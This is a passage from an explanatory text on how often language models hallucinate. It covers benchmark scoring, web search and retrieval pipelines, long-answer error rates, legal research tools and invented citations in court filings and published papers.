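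### Why the two versions are not comparable

Claude 4.1 Opus's score of 4.8 in November 2025 isn't directly comparable with Carbon's 54 a year later, because the questions changed in between. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to show differences between models, along with 600 it had published, which developers could have trained on. It also added new questions and corrected existing ones that were ambiguous or had errors.

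Removing easy questions from a test lowers a model's score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10. Its accuracy is 60% and its net score is 30. If the testers then remove 20 questions that every model gets right, it has 40 right out of 80. Its accuracy falls to 50% and its net score to 12.5. Its hallucination rate stays at 75%, because that rate excludes the questions it got right.

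Most models have lower net scores on v1.1, but Fable 5.1's rose from about 43 to 46, perhaps because the new and corrected questions happened to suit it. No fixed adjustment can therefore convert one version's scores into the other's. The improvement over the year is still clear from the first version alone, where the top score rose from 4.8 to 44.

### SimpleQA and PersonQA

OpenAI uses two other tests of memory in its own reports. One is SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions from the previous section. The other, PersonQA, asks about people, using publicly available facts. OpenAI ran both on its gpt-oss models in August 2025, without letting them browse the web:

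| Model | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong | PersonQA right | PersonQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 15.5% | 53.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| o4-mini | 23.4% | 75.0% | 35.6% | 36.1% |

OpenAI defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b's rate is 78.2% by that definition, but it would be 78.2 / 83.2, or 94%, by Artificial Analysis' definition.

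The models left questions about people unanswered much more often. gpt-oss-120b gave no answer to 21% of the PersonQA questions, compared with 5% of the SimpleQA ones. Post-training may have made it less likely to answer questions about personal facts, though the model card doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI attributes the two models' poor results to their size, since smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more.

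All three models got far fewer SimpleQA questions right than Gemini 3 Pro did in the tests by Kalai and colleagues. Small differences between such results mean little, though, because the way a test is run can affect a score as much as a modest improvement in the model. For example, Kalai and colleagues' accuracy figure for o4-mini is nearly 3 points below the one in the model card.

### Long answers

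All of these tests ask for a single fact, but a chatbot's reply often makes dozens of claims. If each of *n* claims has the same probability *q* of being right, and they are independent of each other, then

P(every claim is right) = *q*ⁿ.

If a reply makes 100 claims, each independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of exactly one error is also about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%.

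| Chance that each claim is right | 10 claims | 50 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

For a reply of 100 claims to have a 95% chance of containing no errors, each claim would need to be about 99.95% likely to be right.

Errors in real replies probably cluster. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, the employer and the list of books wrong together, and each wrong statement becomes context for the next. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 replies of 100 claims each, with 100 errors in total. If the errors are independent, about 63 of the replies contain at least one. If they come in groups of ten within the same reply, at most ten replies contain any, but each of those has at least ten.

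When a model writes a long reply rather than answering a test question, it can also raise its accuracy by leaving out the details it is most likely to get wrong. For example, a reader who asked for a short biography won't notice that it leaves out the person's dissertation, as they would if they had asked for its title. How often models leave out such details depends on their training.

To measure accuracy in long replies, researchers usually split them into claims and check each one. FActScore, a 2023 test by Min and colleagues, does this with biographies, using Wikipedia as the reference. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. Current models are far better, so that figure is mainly useful as a starting point. The method doesn't penalize omissions, so a reply with a few safe claims can score higher than a fuller, more useful one.

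### Hard questions and ordinary ones

The developers of these tests choose questions that are difficult for models. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and OpenAI collected SimpleQA by looking for questions that GPT-4 got wrong. A 22% error rate on such a set therefore partly results from this selection, and it can't be applied to everyday questions about recipes or capital cities.

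A rough calculation shows how much the mix of questions matters. Assume that a model is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions and makes errors on hard ones at the rate it does on AA-Omniscience:

| Share of hard questions | Gemini 4 Carbon's errors | Claude Fable 5.1's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 2.8% | 11.5% |

The 1% is an assumption, but the comparison holds for any low figure. Someone who mostly asks easy questions would find it hard to notice the difference between the two models, while a lawyer or an engineer who asks about obscure details would notice it within a day.

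Such tests are better at comparing models, because every model gets the same questions and instructions. Even then, the best model overall may not be the best in a particular field. In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. All the questions are in English and many of the sources are American or British, so the rankings might be different in other languages. Jackson and colleagues also warn that questions written by GPT-5 may suit OpenAI's models.

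The test's instructions make it unlike ordinary use. Models taking AA-Omniscience are told that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, whereas most people just type their question. Such instructions can greatly change how a model answers, as they did when Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess if unsure. A chatbot that declines to answer a third of the test's hard questions may decline fewer of them without that instruction.

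## What changes when the system looks things up

A chatbot that searches the web still writes its answer one token at a time with the same weights, but the probability of each token now depends on both the question and the retrieved passages. A title that the model learned poorly or not at all during training can become the most probable continuation because a passage contains it. The user can open the passage and compare it with the answer.

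Searching the web removes most errors on short questions with a single answer. GPT-5 got about half the questions on the SimpleQA test right from memory, while *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with thinking and web search. That leaves little room for improvement, since about 3% of the test's own answers may be wrong. Long answers with citations are much harder. In *HalluHard*'s own test, about 30% of the output failed a check even in the best setup with search.

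### From the question to the cited answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot with web access for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. The system goes through six steps.

1. The model decides whether to search. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT searches automatically when a question might benefit from information on the web, and users can also select search themselves.
2. The model writes a query, such as "Adam Kalai PhD thesis 2001". It generates the query from its weights and context like any other text, so errors can enter here. A model that wrongly connects Kalai with Harvard may search for a Harvard thesis.
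3. A search engine ranks pages or passages. One common method, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Another, dense retrieval, turns the query and each passage into vectors and ranks passages by how well the vectors match, so that "dissertation" can find "thesis".
4. Software places the best results in the context. Web pages are often long, so it may cut them into blocks and keep only the most relevant.
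5. The model writes the answer, and attention can now carry the title from the passage to the position where the model is writing.
6. The model attaches a citation, usually by generating a short reference to one of the retrieved sources, which the software turns into a link.

The link in the last step normally leads to a real page, because the software has just fetched it. However, the procedure does not ensure that the sentence beside the link agrees with that page.

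### The original formula and today's search loops

Lewis and colleagues introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in a 2020 paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, retrieved the best few for each question, and calculated the probability of a reply as

P(y | x) ≈ Σⱼ P(zⱼ | x) × Πᵢ P(yᵢ | x, zⱼ, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

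Here *x* is the question, *y* is the reply, *yᵢ* is its *i*th token, and *zⱼ* is one of the retrieved passages. P(*zⱼ* | *x*) is the weight the retriever gives that passage. The product after it is the token-by-token probability from earlier sections, with the passage added to the model's input. The sum adds up these weighted probabilities for all the retrieved passages.

Say the retriever finds the title page of Kalai's thesis and gives it a weight of 0.7, and also finds the Microsoft catalogue entry with the other title and gives it 0.3. If the model would write the right title 90% of the time after reading the title page and 5% of the time after reading the catalogue, the total is

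0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645.

The user would get the right title about 65% of the time. Most of the remaining errors would come from the model accurately copying the wrong page.

Lewis and colleagues trained the part that writes queries together with the part that writes answers. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, their system got 44.5% right with a generator of about 400 million parameters, while a model with 11 billion parameters got 34.5% without looking anything up.

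Current chatbots usually put all the passages into one context, where attention can compare them, instead of calculating this sum. The model can also search again after reading the first results. Fan and colleagues built a loop of this kind to check other models' claims, and they describe it in more detail than most companies describe theirs. A language model writes a query and gets five candidate sources. It picks up to two web pages and one PDF to read in full, then decides whether it has enough evidence or should refine the query, for at most five rounds. The software cuts the collected text into blocks and keeps the most relevant, up to about 1,500 words. A model then judges the claim based on those blocks.

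The loop can recover from a bad first query, which the 2020 system could not do. It also gives the model more decisions to get wrong, including when to stop searching.

### How small failure rates multiply

Take an invented chatbot that searches 95% of the time when it needs to. When it searches, it finds a page with the right answer 90% of the time, and when it has such a page, it reports it correctly 95% of the time. The chance that all three steps succeed is

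0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

At least one step fails for almost one question in five, although no single step fails more than one time in ten. The model will still answer some of those questions correctly. If it answers correctly from memory in half of the cases where it should have searched but didn't, that adds about 2.5 percentage points to its accuracy. In other cases, the model may decline to answer when its search finds nothing useful.

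The weakest step has the most room for improvement. Perfect reading would raise the total from 81% to about 86%, while raising the search engine's success from 90% to 99% would bring it to 89%. Real systems don't come with these figures, and the steps aren't independent, since an obscure subject makes both a bad query and a bad page more likely. But researchers have measured failures at each step.

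### No search, or the wrong page

Search improves an answer only if the model uses it. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built models that look up facts in an external store as they write. Forcing a lookup before each answer, instead of letting the model decide, raised scores by up to 9.3 percentage points. These models were small and experimental, with at most 360 million parameters, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT skips a search it needs.

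Deciding whether to search is probably hardest for a model when the subject is half-familiar. Fan and colleagues asked models without search access about artworks and research papers, some invented and some real but obscure. The models declined more often when the item was invented, and tended to guess about the real but obscure ones. This fits the earlier evidence that a half-familiar name can lead a model to guess. A model that relies on the same sense of familiarity to decide whether to search could skip the search just when it needs one.

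When a system does search, its accuracy depends heavily on whether it retrieves the right passage. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 86.1 on questions where the passage with the answer was retrieved and 54.3 where it wasn't. These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and account for both wrong and missed answers. Feldman and colleagues traced most of their largest model's errors on PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known subjects, to wrong retrievals. Missing retrievals caused fewer errors, and the model rarely misused the right fact when it had it.

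An out-of-date source can do as much damage as an irrelevant one. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 world leaders who had changed between 2016 and 2018. They asked their system who held each post, using a copy of Wikipedia from one of the two years:

| | Wikipedia from 2016 | Wikipedia from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the 2016 leaders | 70% | 12% |
| Right about the 2018 leaders | 4% | 68% |

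The model's weights were the same throughout, so changing the documents was enough to bring the system up to date or make it two years out of date. A web search, however, may return a page from this morning alongside one from 2016, and the model has to determine which applies.

### When memory and the passage disagree

A retrieved passage adds to what the weights contribute, and the two can point to different answers. Suppose a town elected a new mayor, Jones, after a model's training data ended. From memory, the model gives the former mayor, Smith, a score of 5 and Jones a score of 1. Reading a news report about the election raises the score for Jones by 5, to 6. Considering only these two names at temperature 1, the model now writes "Jones" 73% of the time and "Smith" 27% of the time, even though the report is in front of it and correct. (The scores are invented.)

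Crespin and colleagues warn that a model may ignore retrieved evidence or blend it with what it has memorised. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou tested what models do when a retrieved passage contradicts what they have memorised. They asked more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and sports records, and supplied passages with altered answers, some changed to a tenth or ten times the true value. When a model had answered correctly without the passage, it switched to the false answer more than 60% of the time.

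In that experiment, the models should have relied on their memory because the passages were wrong. But relying on memory causes an error when the memory is outdated and the passage is current. The models' choices did partly reflect how reliable each source was. They adopted a false value less often the further it was from the truth, and more often when they had given their own first answer a low probability. A model is therefore most likely to accept a false passage when the falsehood is plausible and the model has little information on the subject, which is also when the user is least likely to notice.

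A system can also answer from memory when retrieval doesn't find the answer. On Natural Questions, the 2020 system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. A user could not have confirmed those answers by reading the passages.

### Real pages that do not support the claim

HalluHard is the most detailed test of cited answers among those discussed here. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two replies, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so every conversation has three replies. Outside programming, the model being tested must cite a source for each factual claim.

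The checking loop described above then tests a sample of up to 1,500 claims for each model in each subject. It checks whether the cited work exists with the details given and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model stated that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge and cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA. The paper exists, but it requires the questions to have answers that do not change over time.

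For programming, a second procedure looks for made-up software packages and functions, and counts the share of whole replies with at least one. Fan and colleagues tested two models both ways:

| Failure rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with thinking | GPT-5.2 with thinking and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
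| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search cut Claude's average error rate roughly in half and GPT-5.2's by nearly a third. It helped most when the answer was in specialist documents. Claude's programming replies and GPT-5.2's legal claims got slightly worse with search, though differences this small may be noise.

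For research questions, search reduced the share of claims with references that didn't exist or had wrong details from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

With search, 93.6% of GPT-5.2's claims had a sound reference, but 46.2% of all its claims had a sound reference and still failed (52.6 − 6.4). So when a reader confirmed that a source existed, the chance that it didn't support the claim was still about one in two for GPT-5.2 (46.2 ÷ 93.6, or 49%) and one in four for Claude (24%).

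Part of the difference between the models arose because GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic pages. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. They could find a paper and perhaps read its abstract, then describe details from the rest of the paper without having read it.

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. A model may state something true but cite the wrong paper for it, which HalluHard counts as a failure, so the 84% for Claude without search doesn't measure how much of what it wrote was untrue. The automatic judge also makes mistakes. When judging whether sources supported about 120 claims, it agreed with the joint verdict of two human annotators 87.9% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The questions are deliberately difficult, with half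 of the research questions based on papers that had only 5 to 30 citations.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation, because the first reply stays in the context. Asking a chatbot to elaborate on a doubtful claim may therefore produce more text based on the same bad source.

The tested models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Within the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, larger and newer models failed less often. But search had already made SimpleQA's short questions easy for models of that generation, so a high score on short questions is poor evidence that a model's citations are reliable in a long answer.

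### News and public information

Tests like these leave out much of what happens in practice. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* makes this point about a test that Google designed and on which Google's own model scored highest. Newsroom work involves messier material and more time pressure than a prepared set of questions.

The largest study of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 replies, in 14 languages, from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies. In 31% the problem was sourcing, such as a missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major inaccuracies, with some replies having both.

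Some of the accuracy errors came from outdated information. ChatGPT, for instance, named Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its replies, far more than the other assistants, mostly because of its sourcing. The assistants refused to answer only about 0.5% of the questions.

The judges worked for organisations whose journalism the chatbots use, often without payment, which may have made them stricter about sourcing than an ordinary reader would be. This matters less for plain errors, such as getting the pope's name wrong. In a smaller BBC study earlier in 2025, 51% of the replies had significant problems, compared with 37% in the BBC's part of the larger study. The assistants improved within a few months, and developers have had more than a year since then to improve them further.

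In a more recent analysis, published in August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several chatbots repeated the misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had written about it. The errors made afterwards are more troubling for search, because a correction was already online. Either the chatbots didn't retrieve it or it didn't outweigh the other information they had.

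Later in 2026, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reported the first results of a longer project. Full Fact put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Researchers graded by hand the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They checked whether each answer was accurate, current, balanced, clear about its sources and consistent from day to day.

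The models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But they repeatedly gave old figures as current or missed policy changes, which can cost someone money if they are asking what they are entitled to. Several models also stated a rule that holds in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. Looking things up doesn't always prevent this error, because a search may return an accurate page about the rule in England to a reader in Scotland.

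The daily repetition matters because the same question can get a wrong answer one day and a right one the next, so a single check can mislead in either direction. The answer can vary because the system chooses tokens partly by chance, and search adds more variation when its results change overnight.

Responsibility for such answers is partly a legal question. In May 2026, a Munich ruling treated the text of Google's AI Overviews as Google's own statements. That matches how the text is produced. A list of links points to other people's writing, but Google's model writes the sentences in an AI Overview, even when every linked page belongs to someone else.

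### Legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first professionals to pay for chatbots that search a trusted collection of documents. Some vendors promised that this would eliminate hallucinations, or at least eliminate invented citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested this in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) with just over 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support it.

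Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4, which had no legal database, on 43%. Retrieval clearly helped, but less than the vendors had advertised. Although Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at about the same rate, Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of the questions accurately and completely, while Ask Practical Law AI answered only about 20% that way because it often declined or gave an incomplete answer.

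These products have changed since 2024, so the figures are too old to guide a purchase. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three newer legal research tools and ChatGPT with practising lawyers. The AI systems scored 74–78% overall and the lawyers 69%. ChatGPT with web search was about as accurate as the specialist tools, though its sources were less authoritative. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Practical Law, took part, so the test doesn't show how far their products have improved.

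HalluHard offers another comparison, because Fan and colleagues took most of its legal questions from the Stanford set. With web search, a third of Claude Opus 4.5's legal claims failed. Westlaw's failure rate in 2024 was also a third, but the Stanford team counted whole answers, and an answer with ten claims has many more chances to fail than a single claim. Counted by whole answers, Claude's rate would probably have been much higher, but Claude also had to search the open web instead of a legal database and answer two follow-up questions.

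### Moving facts out of the weights

A chatbot with search has two sources of facts, its weights and the passages it retrieves, and some of the errors above arise because the two compete. Several experimental designs in 2026 try to reduce that competition by keeping facts out of the weights.

Feldman and colleagues call their system a limited-memory model. Before training, software labels each factual phrase in the text, such as a date or a name, and pairs it with a question that it answers. The training loss skips the labelled phrases, so the model isn't trained to memorise them, but it is trained to produce a special marker just before each one. A second part of the loss trains the model to give that marker a vector similar to the matching question's vector and different from those of other questions.

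After training, whenever the model produces the marker, software takes the vector at that position, finds the closest match in a store of facts, and inserts the matching phrase into the text. The model then continues writing. It doesn't need to write a query, and each inserted fact is linked to the document it came from.

The largest version has 360 million parameters, less than a three-hundredth as many as gpt-oss-120b. The table compares it with an ordinary model of the same size and training data, and with a larger ordinary model trained on far more text. The last column gives the share of correct claims in short biographies.

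| | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 360 million parameters | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 11.9 |
| Limited-memory model | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 33.3 |
| Limited-memory model, store switched off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 16.2 |
| Ordinary model, 1.7 billion parameters | 45.1 | 24.0 | 2.1 | 17.5 |

The score of 21.7 on a checked version of SimpleQA is close to GPT-4o mini's and above Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but those large models were answering from memory, while this tiny one could look things up in its store. With the store off (third row), the model does worse than the ordinary one on all three sets of questions, which shows that the knowledge is in the store. Memory is still useful, since the larger ordinary model (fourth row) did better on TriviaQA, which has more questions about well-known subjects.

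Facts are much easier to change when they are stored outside the model's weights. A developer can remove a fact by deleting its entry, whereas removing it from an ordinary model's weights takes more training and can damage other abilities. But the store is large. In these tests it had about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, and a version that also covered general web text had 2.2 billion. Someone has to mark up the training text and build the store, and may have to adapt the store after further training, because changing the weights changes the vectors the model uses to search it. Even with the store, the 360-million-parameter model was still a weak chatbot, and two-thirds of the claims in its biographies were wrong or unsupported.

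Crespin and colleagues' KARLA adapts existing models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to query a database that someone has already compiled. About 22% of the tokens in its general-knowledge test text came directly from the database, and the software can mark them to show readers which words have a source. The researchers also replaced the results of 10% of the training queries with a failure signal, to teach the models to fall back on their weights when the database has no answer.

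When KARLA relies on that fallback, it predicts text slightly worse than an ordinary model. Crespin and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Across four model sizes, KARLA averaged 5.89 with its database, while models trained on the same text in the ordinary way averaged 7.03. When every query failed, KARLA's average rose to 7.40. The test text was generated from the same database, which is about the most favourable case for a model that can consult it.

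Cohen and colleagues went further by training "knowledgeless" models on text in which software had replaced the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders such as PERSON184. A sentence about where someone was born can still teach the model how such sentences work, but the model can't connect the birthplace with a name that isn't in the text. When a user asks a question, the software replaces the names in the question and the retrieved passages, then puts the real names back into the answer.

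As intended, these models could answer almost nothing from memory. With passages from Wikipedia, they beat ordinary models of the same size and training data:

| | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| FEVER, a fact-checking test | 79.6 | 84.2 |

Cohen and colleagues describe the gains as 20–25%, which is about right for the first two tests, but the gain on FEVER was only about 6%. The knowledgeless models also declined to answer more often, 19% of the time on Natural Questions compared with 11% for the ordinary models. Declining is good when the passages don't contain the answer, and in those cases the knowledgeless model scored 62.7 and the ordinary one 54.3.

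The models are small, and the researchers trained them separately for each test, so it isn't clear that a large general chatbot would show the same advantage. The masking software also missed 10–13% of names, and it may treat "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" as two different people, which could cause errors when a model has only the passage to work from.

Keeping some facts in the weights is also useful because they can help a model resist false passages. In the *ClashEval* experiments, models did this better when the falsehood was far from what they had learned. An ordinary model therefore has at least some basis for rejecting the April Fool's story about the bees, though Google's AI Overview repeated it anyway. A model without knowledge of the world would have to depend on the search engine to leave that page out.

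## Invented references in papers, court filings and code

A chatbot that searches before it writes will usually cite a real page, even when the page doesn't support the sentence beside it. A chatbot writing from memory generates references the same way it generates the rest of its reply, so the cited work may not exist. Researchers have counted invented references in chatbots' replies, scientific papers and court decisions. Their counts seem to conflict, because the newest models rarely invent references, yet the rate in published biomedical papers was still rising at the start of 2026.

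### Why references give generation away

A model easily learns the form of a reference because its training text contains many examples with authors, title, journal, year, volume and pages in a fixed order. But any one reference may appear there only a few times, and its content is largely arbitrary, like a person's birthday. A paper's subject makes some titles more likely than others, but it doesn't determine the exact words or give any clue to the page numbers.

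People can state most facts in many ways, but a paper's title has only one correct wording. If a model gives each correct word of a 12-word title a probability of 95%, it will write the whole title correctly only about 54% of the time (0.95¹²), and a version with one wrong word looks just as convincing.

References are also unusually easy to check. Anyone can search for a paper's title, while it may take an expert to judge whether a paragraph on kidney disease is accurate.

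Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, ran an experiment that separates form from content. They gave four models 144 questions and asked for a short academic paragraph with a list of references, at temperature 0 and without search. Software then looked for each reference in two scholarly databases and scored the closest match:

*s* = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*

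Here *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap in authors' surnames, *y* the agreement of the years and *v* the similarity of the journals or conferences, each from 0 to 1. A reference scoring at least 0.85 counted as existing, one below 0.60 as fabricated, and anything in between as "unresolved". For example, a reference with the right authors, year and journal but a title that only half matches would score 0.70.

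In one version of the task, the researchers also told the models to cite only works from a certain period, typically the last five years.

| Model | Confirmed to exist, any year | Confirmed to exist, recent years only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.8% | 1.1% |

The models almost always put a suitable year in the right place, with at most 2.6% of references falling outside the requested range, but hardly any of the works existed. Recent papers are harder for models to cite correctly because fewer other texts have cited them by the time training ends.

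When the researchers checked 35 unconfirmed references by hand, they found that 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear. The best result in any version of the task was still only 47.5%, from Claude Sonnet when the prompt asked for a survey of the literature.

### A decision that no court made

The best-known invented references come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in New York. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a brief that cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. One was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)". In that notation, the decision begins on page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, and comes from the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Judge P. Kevin Castel's ruling of 22 June 2023 compares the supposed decision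 with real records:

| Part | What ChatGPT wrote | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Varghese and China Southern Airlines | The airline is real, but the appeals court had no such case |
| Volume and page | 925 F.3d 1339 | The page falls inside *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision by another appeals court |
| Court and year | Eleventh Circuit, 2019 | The court is real, and volume 925 does contain decisions from 2019 |
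| Judges | Three appeals judges | All three are real, but one belonged to a different appeals court |
| A precedent it relied on | *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | The Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 1996, at 516 U.S. 217 |

Most of the parts are real or close to something real. In the last row, even the volume number is right, though it belongs to a different series of reports. The parts fit together, since the volume matches the year and the airline suits a dispute about air travel. Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to calculate the year of a journal from its volume number, and ChatGPT may have done something similar, though nobody has traced how it produced this reference. A reader who checked only whether the airline, the court and the judges existed would have found nothing wrong, and would have had to look up the whole combination to discover that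 it was invented.

The lawyers could have discovered that the cases were fake when the airline's lawyers and the court questioned them. Instead they stood by the cases and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained more invented citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He penalized them less for the original mistake than for refusing to correct it.

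### Newer models in the laboratory

In the same year, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews on 42 topics and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations were fabricated, as were 18% of those from GPT-4, which had just come out.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the test in a study of how long published findings about language models stay true. They chose 50 widely cited findings and ran each original set-up on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding they fitted a trend line across the models' release dates and calculated

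*e* = effect on the trend line at the end of September 2026 / effect in the original paper.

An *e* of 1 means the effect is as strong as ever, and 0 means it has gone. Queen and Zou classed findings with an *e* of 0.2 or less as "expired". Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, including fabricated citations, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had strengthened.

A trend line could in principle reach 11%, a fifth of 55%, and still count as "expired", and some individual models could be well above that. Leading models do much better. Queen and Zou report that recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricate citations, though some models still do. Turner (2026), in a blog post about the study and with the same title as it, reads its charts as showing that the best current models are at or close to zero.

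Invented package names and hallucinations about niche subjects have become less of a problem but haven't disappeared. Both involve details that appear rarely in training text, so it makes sense that they would outlast errors on better-known material. A model writing a short review of a broad topic can choose famous papers. It can't do this with HalluHard's questions about little-cited papers, and GPT-5.2 often gave faulty references on those when it couldn't search. A model can therefore do very well on Walters and Wilder's prompts and still invent references when a specialist asks for them.

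Older figures continue to circulate because research takes a long time to publish. Turner gives the example of an April 2026 paper that drew general conclusions about AI from tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The experiment by Zhao, Tang and Qian also tested GPT-4o, along with two small models from 2024, so it is better evidence of how invention works than of how often it happens in current chatbots.

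### Invented references in scientific papers

Laboratory tests measure what a model writes when nobody corrects it. To find out how many invented references end up in papers, Zhao, Wang and colleagues examined 111 million references from 2.5 million papers (*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, 2026). The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from three archives of preprints, which are papers that authors post before journal review.

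The researchers searched for each title in two large databases and found matches for 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works, such as news articles, and software corrected titles it had misread. That left 1.54% unmatched, and the researchers searched for those titles on Google Scholar.

Some references had no match even before ChatGPT, because databases have gaps and authors make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't try to decide which individual references a chatbot had invented. They used the unmatched share from before 2023 as a baseline and attributed the increase since then to language models. If 1.0% of references had no match before and 1.4% have none now, for instance, the method puts the invented share at 0.4%. These are their estimates for August 2025, the last month in the data:

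| Archive | Main subjects | Share of references invented | Number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN had by far the highest rate, about one reference in 52, but contributed only 6% of the total. Projecting the trends to the end of the year gave 146,932 invented references in 2025 across the four archives. The steepest growth began in mid-2024.

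The invented references were spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1. This looks more like many authors accepting a few suggestions without checking them than a small group submitting wholly generated papers. Authors who cited invented works tended to be newer to research. On arXiv, senior authors on these papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers.

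Many invented titles came with invented authors. The real people credited with invented titles had published 69% more papers than those credited in comparable genuine references. The same tendency toward familiar parts appears in the *Varghese* decision and in the attribution of a famous paper to Andrej Karpathy. Names that appear often in training text are more likely to be generated, whether or not they belong with the title.

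Existing checks caught few of the inventions. Manuscripts rejected by arXiv moderators had 4.5 times the rate of invented references, but 78.8% of the inventions still got through. Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with the versions that journals later published, and 85.3% of those references were still there. That figure may be somewhat too high as a measure of editors' failures, because some unmatched references are presumably real works missing from the databases, which an editor would have no reason to remove.

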